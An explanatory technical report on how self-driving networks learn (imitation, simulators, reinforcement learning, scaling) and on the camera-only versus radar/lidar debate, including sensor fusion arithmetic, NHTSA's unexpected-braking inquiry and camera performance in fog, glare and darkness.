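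Real systems do better than the worst case because a drifting car can usually still see the lane markings and steer back. If the car always recovers within k decisions, the expected number of bad decisions is at most about kεT. With recovery within two seconds (k = 20), this upper limit falls from 100 to 2. Achieving the same reduction without teaching recovery would require a network that makes mistakes one-fiftieth as often.

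A network can learn to recover from mistakes only if its training data include situations that need recovery. *OPTED* (2026) describes a family of methods based on DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and the network trains again with these examples added. Developers repeat this process in simulation so that the half-trained network doesn't make its mistakes in real traffic.

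### Learning the wrong reason

A network can also learn to predict drivers' actions from things that did not cause them, a problem called causal confusion. Elluswamy gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Because the network has more than a billion inputs and only two outputs, its training data will contain many such coincidences.

A network is especially likely to rely on the car's own past movement. A stationary car will usually still be stationary a tenth of a second later, so a network can predict most of a driver's actions by continuing whatever the car was doing. It would then score well on recordings but might never pull away from a traffic light. Naumann and colleagues therefore left the car's history out of their network's input. Doing so is a drawback for a camera system, which needs earlier images to judge movement.

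Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested for false cues by removing other vehicles from simulated scenes. The networks left the road more often without other vehicles, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. They had apparently learned to rely on the other cars, for instance as a sign of where the road goes. The effect shrank with more training data but did not vanish.

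The researchers also examined what the networks represented before a collision by training a simple classifier to read the future positions of other vehicles from the networks' internal values. The vehicle about to collide with the car stood out clearly only in the last second, too late to avoid it. When the researchers changed the internal prediction for another vehicle, the imitation network's planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases, often to a safer one. This suggests that the network could often have planned a path that avoided the collision if it had predicted it sooner.

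These networks received vehicle positions and a map but no images, so causal confusion is not limited to systems that use cameras. But video probably makes it worse, because it contains so much that has nothing to do with driving.

### Practising in a simulator

The company comma.ai sells a device that adds supervised driving to ordinary cars, using open-source software called openpilot. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company teaches a driving network to recover from its own errors. The company trained networks in two kinds of simulator and deployed networks from both on the road.

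The first kind is a reprojective simulator. It starts from a recorded image, estimates how far away each pixel is, and calculates what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. If the network steers half a metre to the left, the next image shows the road from there, and the network learns to steer back.

A companion post, also called *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, lists the weaknesses of this method. Other drivers cannot react to the car because the scene is frozen. The simulator has to fill in areas hidden in the original image and gets reflections at night wrong, so the simulated car can move only about 4 metres from the recorded position. These flaws also lead to another case of causal confusion, because they vary with how far the simulator has moved the viewpoint and the network can learn to steer from them.

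The second simulator is a world model, a network that predicts the next images from earlier ones and the car's movement. It also has to supply the right path for the driving network to learn. Because the world model learned from human driving, it cannot work out how to recover on its own either. It is therefore also given images from later in the original recording, which show where the car ends up, and it generates video and a path that lead back there. The driving network learns to produce the same path without the later images.

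In a later release, described in *openpilot 0.11*, the world model has two billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of video, about 42,000 hours. It receives two seconds of past video and one second of future video, and generates up to seven seconds at five images a second. The driving network is much smaller. During practice, the simulator adds delays and errors to the network's steering, acceleration and braking so that the network learns to cope with a car that responds imperfectly.

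Networks trained by reprojection had already reached openpilot's users, first for steering and then for speed. In 2025 the company began using a world model to calculate the training paths, and with version 0.11 the model also generated the video. The company describes the result as the first robot sold to real users that was trained entirely in a learned simulation. The older simulator could not show large changes of speed, and networks trained in it often failed to settle on a sensible motorway speed. The new one fixed much of this, and users of the test version now choose the network's own speed control more often than the conventional one, though their preference is not evidence of safety. Openpilot requires a supervising driver, and in 2025 it still used radar to help control speed, so its success is weak evidence about whether a car can drive with only cameras and nobody at the wheel.

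Gao and colleagues used openpilot's network to measure how much practice adds to copying. They kept the part that processes images fixed and retrained only the part that plans the path. They also gave the network a route, which the original could not use. The table shows the results in 433 simulated scenes built from real recordings.

| Version of the network | Scenes failed | Left the road or route | Caused a front collision | Other |
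|---|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 247 | 132 | 38 | 77 |
| Trained further on human recordings | 91 | 56 | 15 | 20 |
| Also trained on its own simulated drives | 35 | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| Same, without a rule limiting speed behind other cars | 103 | 19 | 76 | 8 |

Practice cut failures from 91 to 35 with the same camera and image processing, so the gain came entirely from learning to drive. Longer training and more copying of human recordings brought no measurable benefit. But practice didn't reduce front collisions at all, because the researchers used it only to correct steering. Limiting those collisions depended on a hand-written speed rule, and they rose fivefold without it. The researchers tuned their method on these test scenes, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they should, although the method also came third in a competition with hidden test scenes.

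### Rewards after imitation

Reinforcement learning includes dangerous situations in training. The network drives in a simulator and receives a reward rₜ at each step, and training makes actions more likely if they lead to a high total Σ γᵗrₜ. The factor γ gives later rewards less weight. In *Apollo World* (2026), γ is 0.99, so a collision 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The network loses reward for collisions, passing too close to things, straying from recorded human driving and making slow progress. Training also keeps part of the imitation loss, to stop the network from earning reward by driving in ways no person would.

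Most developers add reinforcement learning after imitation, because an untrained network would crash for a very long time before it learned anything. Even then, it takes a lot of computation because, as *OPTED* explains, it needs a great many steps, and for a camera system the simulator must draw new images at each one. *OPTED* avoids much of this computation by first training a teacher that needs no images. The camera network then learns from the teacher's answers in the situations that its own driving leads to.

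In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) see two other problems. The network can drift away from what it learned by imitation, and its starting point limits how good it can become. They therefore train an imitation network and a reinforcement-learning network side by side, and the reinforcement-learning network improves the imitation network's plan.

The results so far are encouraging but come from simulators. In Jeon and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning led to far fewer collisions than imitation, even though it used at most 10,000 scenes and imitation used up to about 80,000. In the collisions that remained, the model still recognised the dangerous vehicle too late. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese electronics and car company, also reports fewer collisions in simulation after reinforcement learning in a world model. NVIDIA's *Taking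 Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents a driving model that other companies can build on. It has 32 billion parameters, accepts images from all around the car, and uses reinforcement learning after its initial training.

A network trained in a simulator can only learn about accidents that the simulator reproduces realistically. If simulated pedestrians never step out from behind a van, the network gets no reward for driving as if one might.

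### What more data improves

Supporters of learned driving often argue that a system will keep getting safer as its fleet records more video. Researchers test this by training similar networks on different amounts of data and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to the results.

Naumann and colleagues tested how a camera-only network improves with more training data, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured how far the predicted position was from the real one after three seconds. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error from 94 to 91 centimetres. They estimated that another 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5%, which is less than 5 centimetres, would take 273,000.

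The fitted curve has the form y = βxᶜ + ε∞, where x is the number of hours of data, c is negative, and ε∞ is an error that no amount of data removes. It predicts that unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7% from its level at 8,192 hours. This limit is partly due to the network's very small size. A version with about 70% more parameters reached the same accuracy with around 3,000 hours. Tesla's whole fleet drives 273,000 hours in less than two hours, if the company's claimed daily total is right.

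More seriously, when the networks drove in a simulator on two motorway routes with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving beyond 256 hours of training data, at about a kilometre. Training on 32 times as much data improved the networks' predictions but not their driving, and a larger planning part did not help either. The researchers partly blame covariate shift, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that practice helps where more recordings do not. Differences between simulated and real images may also have contributed.

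At Waymo, Baniodeh and colleagues found a more favourable trend when they trained 84 networks on up to 447,000 hours of driving. As computing power increased, and network size and data grew together, failures in simulation fell steadily along a similar curve. Using ten times as much computing power efficiently required a network about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, so driving seems to need more data relative to network size.

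The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of their disagreement. Waymo's networks received the positions of road users, a map and the state of traffic lights, while NVIDIA's received only single moments of video. At each step, Waymo's software also generated 128 possible plans and chose one close to the others, which filters out odd decisions. The studies also counted different things. Waymo counted a scene as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the number of failures can fall because the car has become less hesitant, with no change in collisions.

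The two curves support the claim that more data makes a network drive more like a person, provided the network grows too. Neither measures crashes on the road, so they don't show how quickly the network's crash rate will fall.

### Whether the gains reach rare events

Serious accidents are so rare that they hardly affect a network's average error. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving would probably appear once or not at all in NVIDIA's 8,192 hours, and about 45 times in Waymo's 447,000 hours. Those 45 cases would make up less than a millionth of Waymo's 60 million clips, so a network could handle all of them badly without a visible change in its average error.

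The same arithmetic is the best argument for a very large fleet. Cars that drive 4.4 million hours a day would encounter this situation about 440 times a day. The advantage depends on how well Tesla's triggers detect the situation and send back the right clip. Tesla has not published how many such situations the triggers miss.

Collecting more ordinary driving does not remove the rare cases from the training data, and a developer can show those cases to the network more often. Some researchers still think the extra data is harmful. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* says of its effect on the problem of rare cases that "It dilutes it", which goes a little too far. However, repeating the same 45 examples teaches the network less than 45 new ones would. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) finds that standard tests also contain too few dangerous situations.

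Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, tested whether choosing clips works better than simply adding them. They started with a camera network trained on real driving and a large pool of artificial clips. For each clip, their method uses the network's gradients (the changes that training on the clip would cause) to estimate how the clip would alter the network's driving. It then uses the network's results on a separate set of real scenes to judge whether that change is desirable. The table gives scores out of 100 on two tests, one of ordinary scenes and one of difficult scenes.

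| Training data | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Real driving only | 84.8 | 27.9 |
| Plus a random quarter of the pool | 85.7 | 29.2 |
| Plus the whole pool | 85.5 | 31.3 |
| Plus the quarter chosen by PAD | 88.3 | 32.9 |

On ordinary scenes, training on the whole pool of clips worked no better than training on a random quarter of it. On difficult scenes, the whole pool was two points better than the random quarter, but a well-chosen quarter was better still. Even the best result on difficult scenes was poor. Different networks also benefited from different clips, so a company cannot choose one ideal set and keep it for every later version of its network.

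Another way to get rare examples is to turn ordinary single-camera videos of unusual events into the multi-camera recordings that a driving network needs, as in *OpenLongTail* (2026). Training on these recordings made networks more robust in simulation, but the benefit depended on how closely the videos resembled the test events. A thousand clips of animals on country roads, for example, may do little to prepare a car for a fallen motorcyclist.

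### What is particular to cameras

Most of the reasons for having a car learn to drive apply whatever sensors it uses. Rules for handling a puddle are just as hard to write when a lidar has measured it. A network can pass on uncertainty, practise recovering from its mistakes and learn from rewards with any kind of input. Waymo's scaling results, for example, came from networks that used no images.

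Cameras have an advantage in supplying data because they are cheap enough to fit to every car. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Kurek links the company's reliance on "scalable" sensors, such as cameras and microphones, to limits on cost and power. A large fleet of customers' cars makes it conceivable to collect 440 examples a day of a very rare event. This advantage may not last if carmakers such as Rivian fit lidar to customers' cars, but those cars will take years to become as numerous as Tesla's are today.

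The other advantage is that the internet has plenty of video but hardly any lidar recordings. Tesla's newest version learned partly from internet videos, and *OpenLongTail* depends on them. A developer that uses lidar can also train its camera network on these videos, but can't use them to train the part that interprets lidar.

Video is an inefficient way to describe a road. A lidar with 128 beams that rotates ten times a second and takes a measurement every tenth of a degree produces about 140 million points in half a minute. Seven cameras produce 38 billion pixels in that time, and the network still has to estimate distances from them.

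## Arguments for and against adding radar and lidar

Every developer in this dispute uses cameras, but they disagree about what radar and lidar add to a car that already has good cameras and a well-trained network. Tesla argues that the extra sensors add cost and confusion, while Waymo argues that a driverless car will never be safe enough without them.

### People drive by sight

Musk and Karpathy argued that because people drive with two eyes and a brain, images must contain enough information for driving. A computer can also watch every direction at once, and it isn't impaired by alcohol, fatigue or phones. If most crashes come from such lapses, a camera-only car could be much safer than a human driver even if it saw no better.

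Miller objects that people also use hearing and the feel of the road, and that their eyes have separate cells for dim light, which he thinks cameras still cannot match. His point about hearing and touch is weaker now, because newer Teslas use microphones and any car can measure its own motion. He adds that human drivers set a low standard, with about 1.19 million road deaths a year worldwide, but those deaths are not necessarily due to the limits of eyesight. Miller attributes more than 90% of crashes at least partly to human error, and a camera-only car could avoid errors caused by inattention. Extra sensors matter most in crashes where even an attentive driver could not have seen the hazard in time.

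Because people drive with human eyes and brains, their example shows that driving by sight is possible but doesn't establish that eight car cameras and an onboard computer can do it.

Karpathy's second argument was that engineers designed signs, traffic lights and lane markings for human vision. This is a good reason to have cameras but a weak reason to leave out lidar, because a car must also detect things that weren't designed to be seen, such as a fallen tree or a dark tyre on a dark road. He also called lidar "a crutch", arguing that it lets a team make quick progress without solving vision, which the team will have to do anyway. That was a serious point in 2019, but it concerns how a team should spend its time rather than how safe the finished car is.

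### Cheap cameras and cheaper lidar

Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo car may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, compared with perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's equipment. With this equipment in every car it sold, Tesla had collected more than a billion miles of driving data by then, compared with about ten million for Waymo.

Lidar has since become much cheaper. A lidar from the American maker Velodyne cost more than $75,000 in 2007, and by 2020 the company's automotive units cost about $500 at production volumes. Castillo says Rivian now pays a few hundred dollars per lidar. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in a March 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that a decent automotive radar costs tens of dollars. He compared the cost of Waymo's sixth-generation equipment to that of a "fancy" driver-assistance system, without giving a figure.

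Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports hearing that a complete Waymo vehicle will soon cost around $60,000, which would leave Tesla a cost advantage of about $20,000 per vehicle. If a robotaxi lasts 300,000 miles, the difference is about 7 cents a mile, a modest price if the sensors prevent serious crashes or let the car drive in more kinds of weather. But for a carmaker, a $300 lidar adds $300 million to the cost of a million cars, and many of their owners may only ever use supervised driving.

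The Chinese carmakers XPeng and BYD and the American carmaker Rivian all use radar alongside cameras, but they have made different choices about lidar. XPeng began leaving it out of new models in late 2024. BYD announced a range of driver-assistance systems in February 2025 in which the more expensive versions have lidar and the cheapest combines cameras with radar. Rivian is adding lidar to its cameras and radar.

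### Measuring directly

Lidar and radar measure the distance and speed that camera software has to infer. Supporters of camera-only driving can answer that the software has time to refine a poor first estimate as the car approaches an object, but this works only if the cameras detect the object early enough.

Lidar can sometimes detect what no camera could. On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov described a Waymo in San Francisco edging around a stopped bus. The car slowed and swung wider for a pedestrian on the far side of the bus before that person came into view. Engineers later found that lidar pulses had passed under the bus and reflected faintly off the person's moving feet. One case doesn't show how often this matters, and the detection depended on software that could interpret a very noisy signal.

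Cameras, radar and lidar also fail in different conditions, but a second sensor helps only if the software acts on its data. Miller recounts two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit white lorry trailers crossing the road. He blames the vision system, which failed to detect a pale trailer against a bright sky. Both cars also had radar, but it did not prevent either crash.

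### What a backup is worth

Suppose cameras miss 1 hazard in 10,000 and a second sensor misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent and the car reacts when either sensor detects something, it misses a hazard only when both fail:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The assumption of independence is doubtful. In a common-cause failure, one event defeats two supposedly independent safeguards together. Thick dust can blind both cameras and lidar, and one electrical fault can switch both off. If a share c of the camera misses has such a cause, p is the camera's miss rate and q is the second sensor's, then the chance that both miss is

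P = c·p + (1 − c)·p·q

With c = 0.1, this is 0.00001 + 0.00000009, or about 1 in 100,000. That is a tenth of the figure for cameras alone, but a hundred times the figure from the first calculation. Improving the second sensor would barely help, because q affects only the second, much smaller term. Reducing the share of common causes from a tenth to a hundredth would help much more, lowering the result to about 1 in 900,000.

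The tenth is only an illustration, and the true share could be higher. In the nuScenes comparison by Cao and colleagues, lidar also missed 58% of the objects that the camera detector missed. This is a reason not to multiply the two miss rates, which would assume that the sensors fail independently, although the figure is not an estimate for emergencies. Mobileye uses two parallel subsystems to try to keep failures independent.

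A backup sensor also adds false alarms. Suppose the cameras would make the car brake needlessly once every 10,000 miles, and the second sensor would do so five times over the same distance. The table compares three simple rules.

| Rule | Hazards missed | Needless braking per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Brake if either sensor detects something | 1 in 10 million if independent, about 1 in 100,000 with common causes | up to 6 |
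| Brake only if both do | about 11 in 10,000 | almost none |

Braking only when both sensors detect a hazard is the worst rule for safety, because the car misses every hazard that either sensor misses. Braking when either sensor detects one is much safer, but it makes the ride less pleasant and can lead to rear-end collisions.

### When sensors disagree

The argument that extra sensors confuse the system rests on this trade-off. Castillo describes every additional sensor as "one more input the software has to sort out when they disagree". If radar reports an obstacle that the cameras do not detect, software that always follows the radar will brake for harmless echoes, but the radar is useless if the software always follows the cameras. Tesla's older software was open to this criticism because, according to Miller, it handled radar as a separate stream that could override the rest.

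Good fusion does not pick a winner. When two sensors measure the same distance, the standard method weights each reading by its precision. For readings z₁ and z₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is

z = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If cameras measure a car's distance as 51 metres with an error of 1 metre, and radar measures it as 49.5 metres with an error of half a metre, the radar reading gets four times the weight when the two are combined. The combined estimate is 49.8 metres. If the two errors are independent, its error is about 0.45 metres, which is smaller than the error of either reading even though the readings disagree.

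When sensors disagree about whether something is there, software cannot average their readings and has to consider how likely each sensor is to be wrong in the present conditions. Suppose radar detects 90% of real obstacles and gives a false echo 1% of the time. A radar detection then multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 90. In clear daylight, cameras might miss only 1% of obstacles, so if they see nothing, the odds fall by a factor of about 100. Together the two readings leave the odds almost unchanged, and the car should not brake hard. In thick fog, cameras might miss 90% of obstacles, so seeing nothing barely lowers the odds, and the two readings together raise them about 81-fold.

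Waymo's Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that each type of sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns its readings into features, and that all the features enter one system. The software does not form three separate views of the road and compare them. Training can teach such a network to rely less on cameras in the dark without calculating this explicitly, provided the training data include enough driving in the dark.

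Adding a sensor can still make results worse. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a study of detection in bad weather, added radar to a lidar detector in a simple way and tested it on real recordings. The detector did slightly worse than lidar alone, both in clear or overcast weather and in fog. People who object that sensors can conflict are right that fusion takes work, but they would be wrong to conclude that disagreement between sensors is necessarily harmful.

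### Unexpected braking as a test

Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 was a rough test of whether conflicts between radar and cameras were the main cause of needless braking. If they were, removing radar should have reduced it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated complaints from that period.

In February 2022, NHTSA opened its inquiry into Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and estimates that the inquiry covered 416,000 cars. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), raises the number of cars to 695,000 but gives only 314 complaints for the same date. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with nothing ahead of them. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on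 the road. Some of these events were certainly real, since NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) refers to 148 recorded clips of false slowdowns. NHTSA identified no collisions.

The NHTSA inquiry covered cars with and without radar. Tesla stopped fitting radar in May 2021, so only 2021 models built before then had it. NHTSA gives neither a breakdown nor separate complaint rates for the two groups. Even the cars with radar may not have been using it, because Tesla also moved older cars to camera-only software.

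The limited evidence goes against the conflict argument. NHTSA writes that some of the pattern in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone in mid-2021. Electrek reported that owners of older Model 3 and Model Y cars also noticed more unexpected braking, especially after the camera-only software arrived that May. But complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake unexpectedly. NHTSA notes that their number rose around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage. The camera-only software was also new, so its faults may have been due more to immaturity than to the missing radar.

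In February and March 2022, Tesla released updates aimed at unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. On 2 July 2026 the agency announced that it had closed the inquiry, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports. It cited the low hazard to drivers but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

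Some owners may simply have stopped complaining, but the large fall in complaints suggests that software can greatly reduce needless braking in a camera-only car. The case therefore doesn't favour fusion much either. It mainly weakens the claim that Tesla had to remove radar to stop needless braking.

### Whether camera-only safety levels off

Dolgov made Waymo's case in a talk at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, reported in August 2026. He accepted that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But he said that for a driverless car much safer than a person, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early" (CleanTechnica, *Waymo CEO*, 2026).

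He connected this to what engineers call the nines of reliability. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before it. A technology that improves quickly at first can therefore look like the best choice but stop improving before it is good enough.

Early progress cannot settle whether a camera-only car needs radar or lidar. Suppose such a car makes some serious errors that better software can remove, plus one per million miles because its cameras could not show the hazard. When software errors fall from one per 1,000 miles to one per 10,000, the total also falls almost tenfold, because the camera errors are still a tiny share of it. Once software errors are down to one per million miles, the total is two per million, and even perfect software could only halve it. According to Electrek, Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without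 a driver by August 2026, far too few to show whether their cameras impose such a limit.

Dolgov supported his claim with examples, including a dust storm in Phoenix where the camera image showed almost nothing while lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In other examples, people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chased dogs across an unlit street. He also showed a Waymo that had a tree branch stuck to it and used its unobstructed sensors to drive back to the depot. Those sensors clearly acted as backups, although Dolgov said in the same talk that the sensors are not backups to each other.

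The examples show that lidar can detect people whom a camera barely registers, but not how often this happens, what a camera-only car would have done, or where its safety would level off. Measuring where it levels off would require comparing error rates for the same system trained with and without lidar at several stages of development, and neither report of the talk mentions such a comparison. Waymo's low crash rate reflects its whole system, so it can't isolate the effect of lidar.

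Dolgov's March interview suggests that software accounts for part of the gap. He discussed EMMA, a research model that Waymo built by adapting a general model trained on images and text to plan a path from camera images. He said it drives well in normal conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. He then described three remedies that a camera-only developer could adopt: practice in simulation, a second model that judges the driving, and a structured description of the scene.

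A camera-only car can also slow down or stop when it cannot see well. Weak sensing would then lead mainly to slower trips and suspended service rather than crashes. However, the car has to notice the problem in time and find somewhere safe to stop, which is hard on a motorway.

### Removing lidar and measuring the driving

Some researchers have come closer to the comparison needed to test Dolgov's claim. They train a driving network with and without lidar, then score how well each version drives or plans. However, their tests contain few of the rare hazards he has in mind. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 but are not comparable between rows.

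| Study | Test | Cameras only | Cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TransFuser* (2022) | Simulated routes | 45.2 | 61.2 |
| *NAVSIM* (2024) | Short plans on real recordings | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| *WZPlanner* (2026) | Simulated road works | 63.0 | 64.4 |

Lidar made the largest difference in *TransFuser*, on 100 secret routes in the CARLA driving simulator. CARLA's score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and other infractions. The version with lidar completed 87% of the route on average and the camera version 66%, while their penalty factors were almost equal. Lidar therefore mainly helped the car get further. The camera version probably committed infractions somewhat more often per kilometre, though, because it had a similar penalty factor over a shorter distance.

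*NAVSIM* tested the same pair of designs and found almost no difference between them. Its test is easier in one respect, because other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the car does. The lidar input reached only 32 metres. The researchers suspect that the wide-angle front camera supplied most of the information needed to score well, partly because the scoring ignores some collisions from behind.

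In *WZPlanner*, the version with lidar scored better in clear weather and storms, while the camera version scored slightly better in fog. The camera version had 45 collisions and the lidar version had 47. But in both versions, a separate lidar controlled the car's speed and could stop it, so the experiment measured only how much lidar helped with choosing a path.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that a network drove best in CARLA with cameras, lidar and radar together. They also found that changes in training improved driving with the same sensors. Their network learned from a simulated expert that could react to vehicles hidden from the network's sensors. Limiting the expert to what the network could plausibly perceive raised the score on a set of long routes from 22.5 to 34.1. Changing how the network received its route then raised the score to 42.1.

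Network design has a similar effect on the *NAVSIM* test. *DR-VLA* (2026) lists scores of 91.7 for iPad, a camera-only network, and 91.2 for DiffusionDriveV2, which also uses lidar. Both score more than seven points higher than the 2024 networks, whereas removing lidar from one of the 2024 networks lowered its score by only 0.2 points.

*Radar2Plan* (2026) used real recordings from 4D radar, which measures an object's height as well as its distance, direction and speed. Adding this radar to cameras, lidar or both generally improved the planned path, most of all in bad weather and poor light. But the network never controlled a car, so the gain may not carry over to driving.

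## Glare, fog, dust and darkness

Cameras lose information in bad weather and poor light, and a camera-only car can slow down or warn its driver only if it detects the loss. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's FSD can fail to detect it, and the agency's investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars.

### What happens to the image

Each pixel in a camera collects light during the exposure and can hold only a limited amount. When the sun is in the picture, the pixels around it fill up and record plain white (saturation), so that part of the image contains no detail. Sunlight also reflects between the surfaces of the lens and scatters off specks on the windscreen. This stray light (flare) adds a pale haze to the rest of the image. A shorter exposure prevents saturation but leaves shaded areas too dark, so many car cameras combine several exposures. Combining exposures doesn't remove flare, because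 the stray light has already mixed with the light from the road when it reaches the sensor.

At night a camera collects too little light. Photons arrive at random, so the count in a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one image to the next. This variation is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100, which is enough to hide a pedestrian whose coat is 10% darker than the road behind. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces this noise but also removes detail. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image, since a car at 100 km/h travels almost a metre in a thirtieth of a second.

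Fog scatters light from an object out of the camera's line of sight and scatters other light into it. Contrast therefore falls exponentially with distance:

C = C₀·e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast between the object and its background in clear air, d is the distance, and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so if visibility is 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre. A car 50 metres ahead then keeps e^(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast. In fog twice as dense, it would keep only 5%. Software can stretch the remaining contrast, but this magnifies the noise by the same factor. Airborne dust has a similar effect but is often patchy, so a car can drive from clear air into a thick cloud within a second.

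A raindrop on the glass in front of a camera blurs part of the image, and mud blocks part of it. Wipers clean the windscreen in front of Tesla's forward cameras but don't reach the side cameras. Residue can build up on the inside of the windscreen, and Tesla has added an alert for it, according to release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.6*. Fred Lambert writes in Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* that condensation can form inside the camera housing and that the software sometimes misses it. This is his own observation, not a finding by NHTSA.

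### Radar and lidar in the same conditions

Fog barely affects car radar because the waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a droplet. Darkness and sunlight do not affect it. Radar is therefore the best complement to cameras in fog and dust, although its image is coarse.

Darkness does not affect lidar, and filters that admit only the laser's wavelength block most sunlight. Fog is a much bigger problem, because droplets scatter laser light about as strongly as visible light, and the pulse crosses the fog twice. In the example above, the echo from a car 50 metres away has e^(−3), or 5%, of the strength it would have in clear air. Droplets near the sensor also produce echoes, which can look like a solid object.

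Lidar has one advantage over a camera in fog. Echoes from nearby droplets arrive before the echo from the car ahead, so software can separate them by time, whereas a camera adds up all the light from each direction. This helps only while the car's echo is strong enough to detect. Very dense fog causes both lidar and cameras to fail, which is called a common-cause failure.

### Tests under controlled conditions

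*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on cameras by degrading the images in ordinary recordings from nuScenes. Artificial fog or excess brightness lowered the overall score of BEVFormer, a well-known camera detector, by about a fifth. Darkness halved it, and snow cut it by almost two thirds. Edited images are only a rough substitute for real conditions. For example, brightening a whole picture does not reproduce a low sun. A detector trained on degraded images would probably lose less of its score.

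Track tests use real sensors, but few compare complete systems fairly. In early 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American crash-testing body, published results from night tests of automatic emergency braking with a pedestrian dummy, which wore reflective clothing in some runs. A Honda and a Mazda, which both combine a camera with radar, hit the dummy in more than four fifths of their runs. A Subaru with two cameras and no radar hit it only once. Radar did not guarantee a better result in the dark, and the quality of the cameras and software seems to have mattered more.

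In a March 2025 video, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla towards a child-sized dummy using Autopilot, a simpler driver-assistance system than FSD. The Tesla stopped when bright lights shone at it, but hit the dummy in thick artificial fog and in a heavy artificial downpour. A car with lidar from Luminar stopped in all three tests. The video is weak evidence about FSD because Rober did not use it, and he ran too few tests to estimate a failure rate. The lidar car may also have stopped because it detected the dense water or fog rather than the dummy, although stopping would still be the right response.

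### Noticing that the cameras cannot see

Degradation detection is the function that should respond when cameras no longer see well enough. The software has to detect that the images have got worse and estimate how far the car can still see. It then has to slow the car or warn the driver, and hand over control while there is still time to act.

Poor visibility is hard for a camera system to detect, because a detector that finds no vehicles gives the same output for an empty road as for a white image. Developers therefore use separate signals, such as low contrast or low confidence, or train another network to recognise poor visibility. Tesla appears to have trained such a network. In a letter to the company, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how it trained and tested two functions called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

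A car needs to judge how severe the conditions are to choose a safe speed. If it can recognise an obstacle 50 metres ahead, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop in time from about 83 km/h. If it can see only 30 metres, the limit is about 62 km/h. Tesla's software slows down in some cases. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions, UPLs* (2025) describes a drive through a downpour in which the car limited its top speed and displayed a message about poor road conditions. The car did not show the "FSD degraded" message that usually appears when rain, snow or dirt reduces visibility.

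A warning that comes only after visibility is lost is often too late. Suppose a car enters a dust cloud at 65 mph, or 29 metres a second, and a stopped vehicle stands 60 metres inside it. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 60 metres, so even an instant reaction at the edge of the cloud would barely be enough. If the software takes one second to recognise the dust and sound an alert, the driver has about one second left before the collision. The car has to recognise the cloud from outside and slow down before entering it.

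False alarms are the main reason not to make the software very sensitive. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute out of 1,000, and the software detects 99% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Only about 9% of its alerts would be correct, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more real cases.

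NHTSA has asked Tesla how changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless slowdowns affected the number of missed cases. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to annoy drivers less, but a silent yellow message is easier to overlook, especially for a driver who is no longer watching closely.

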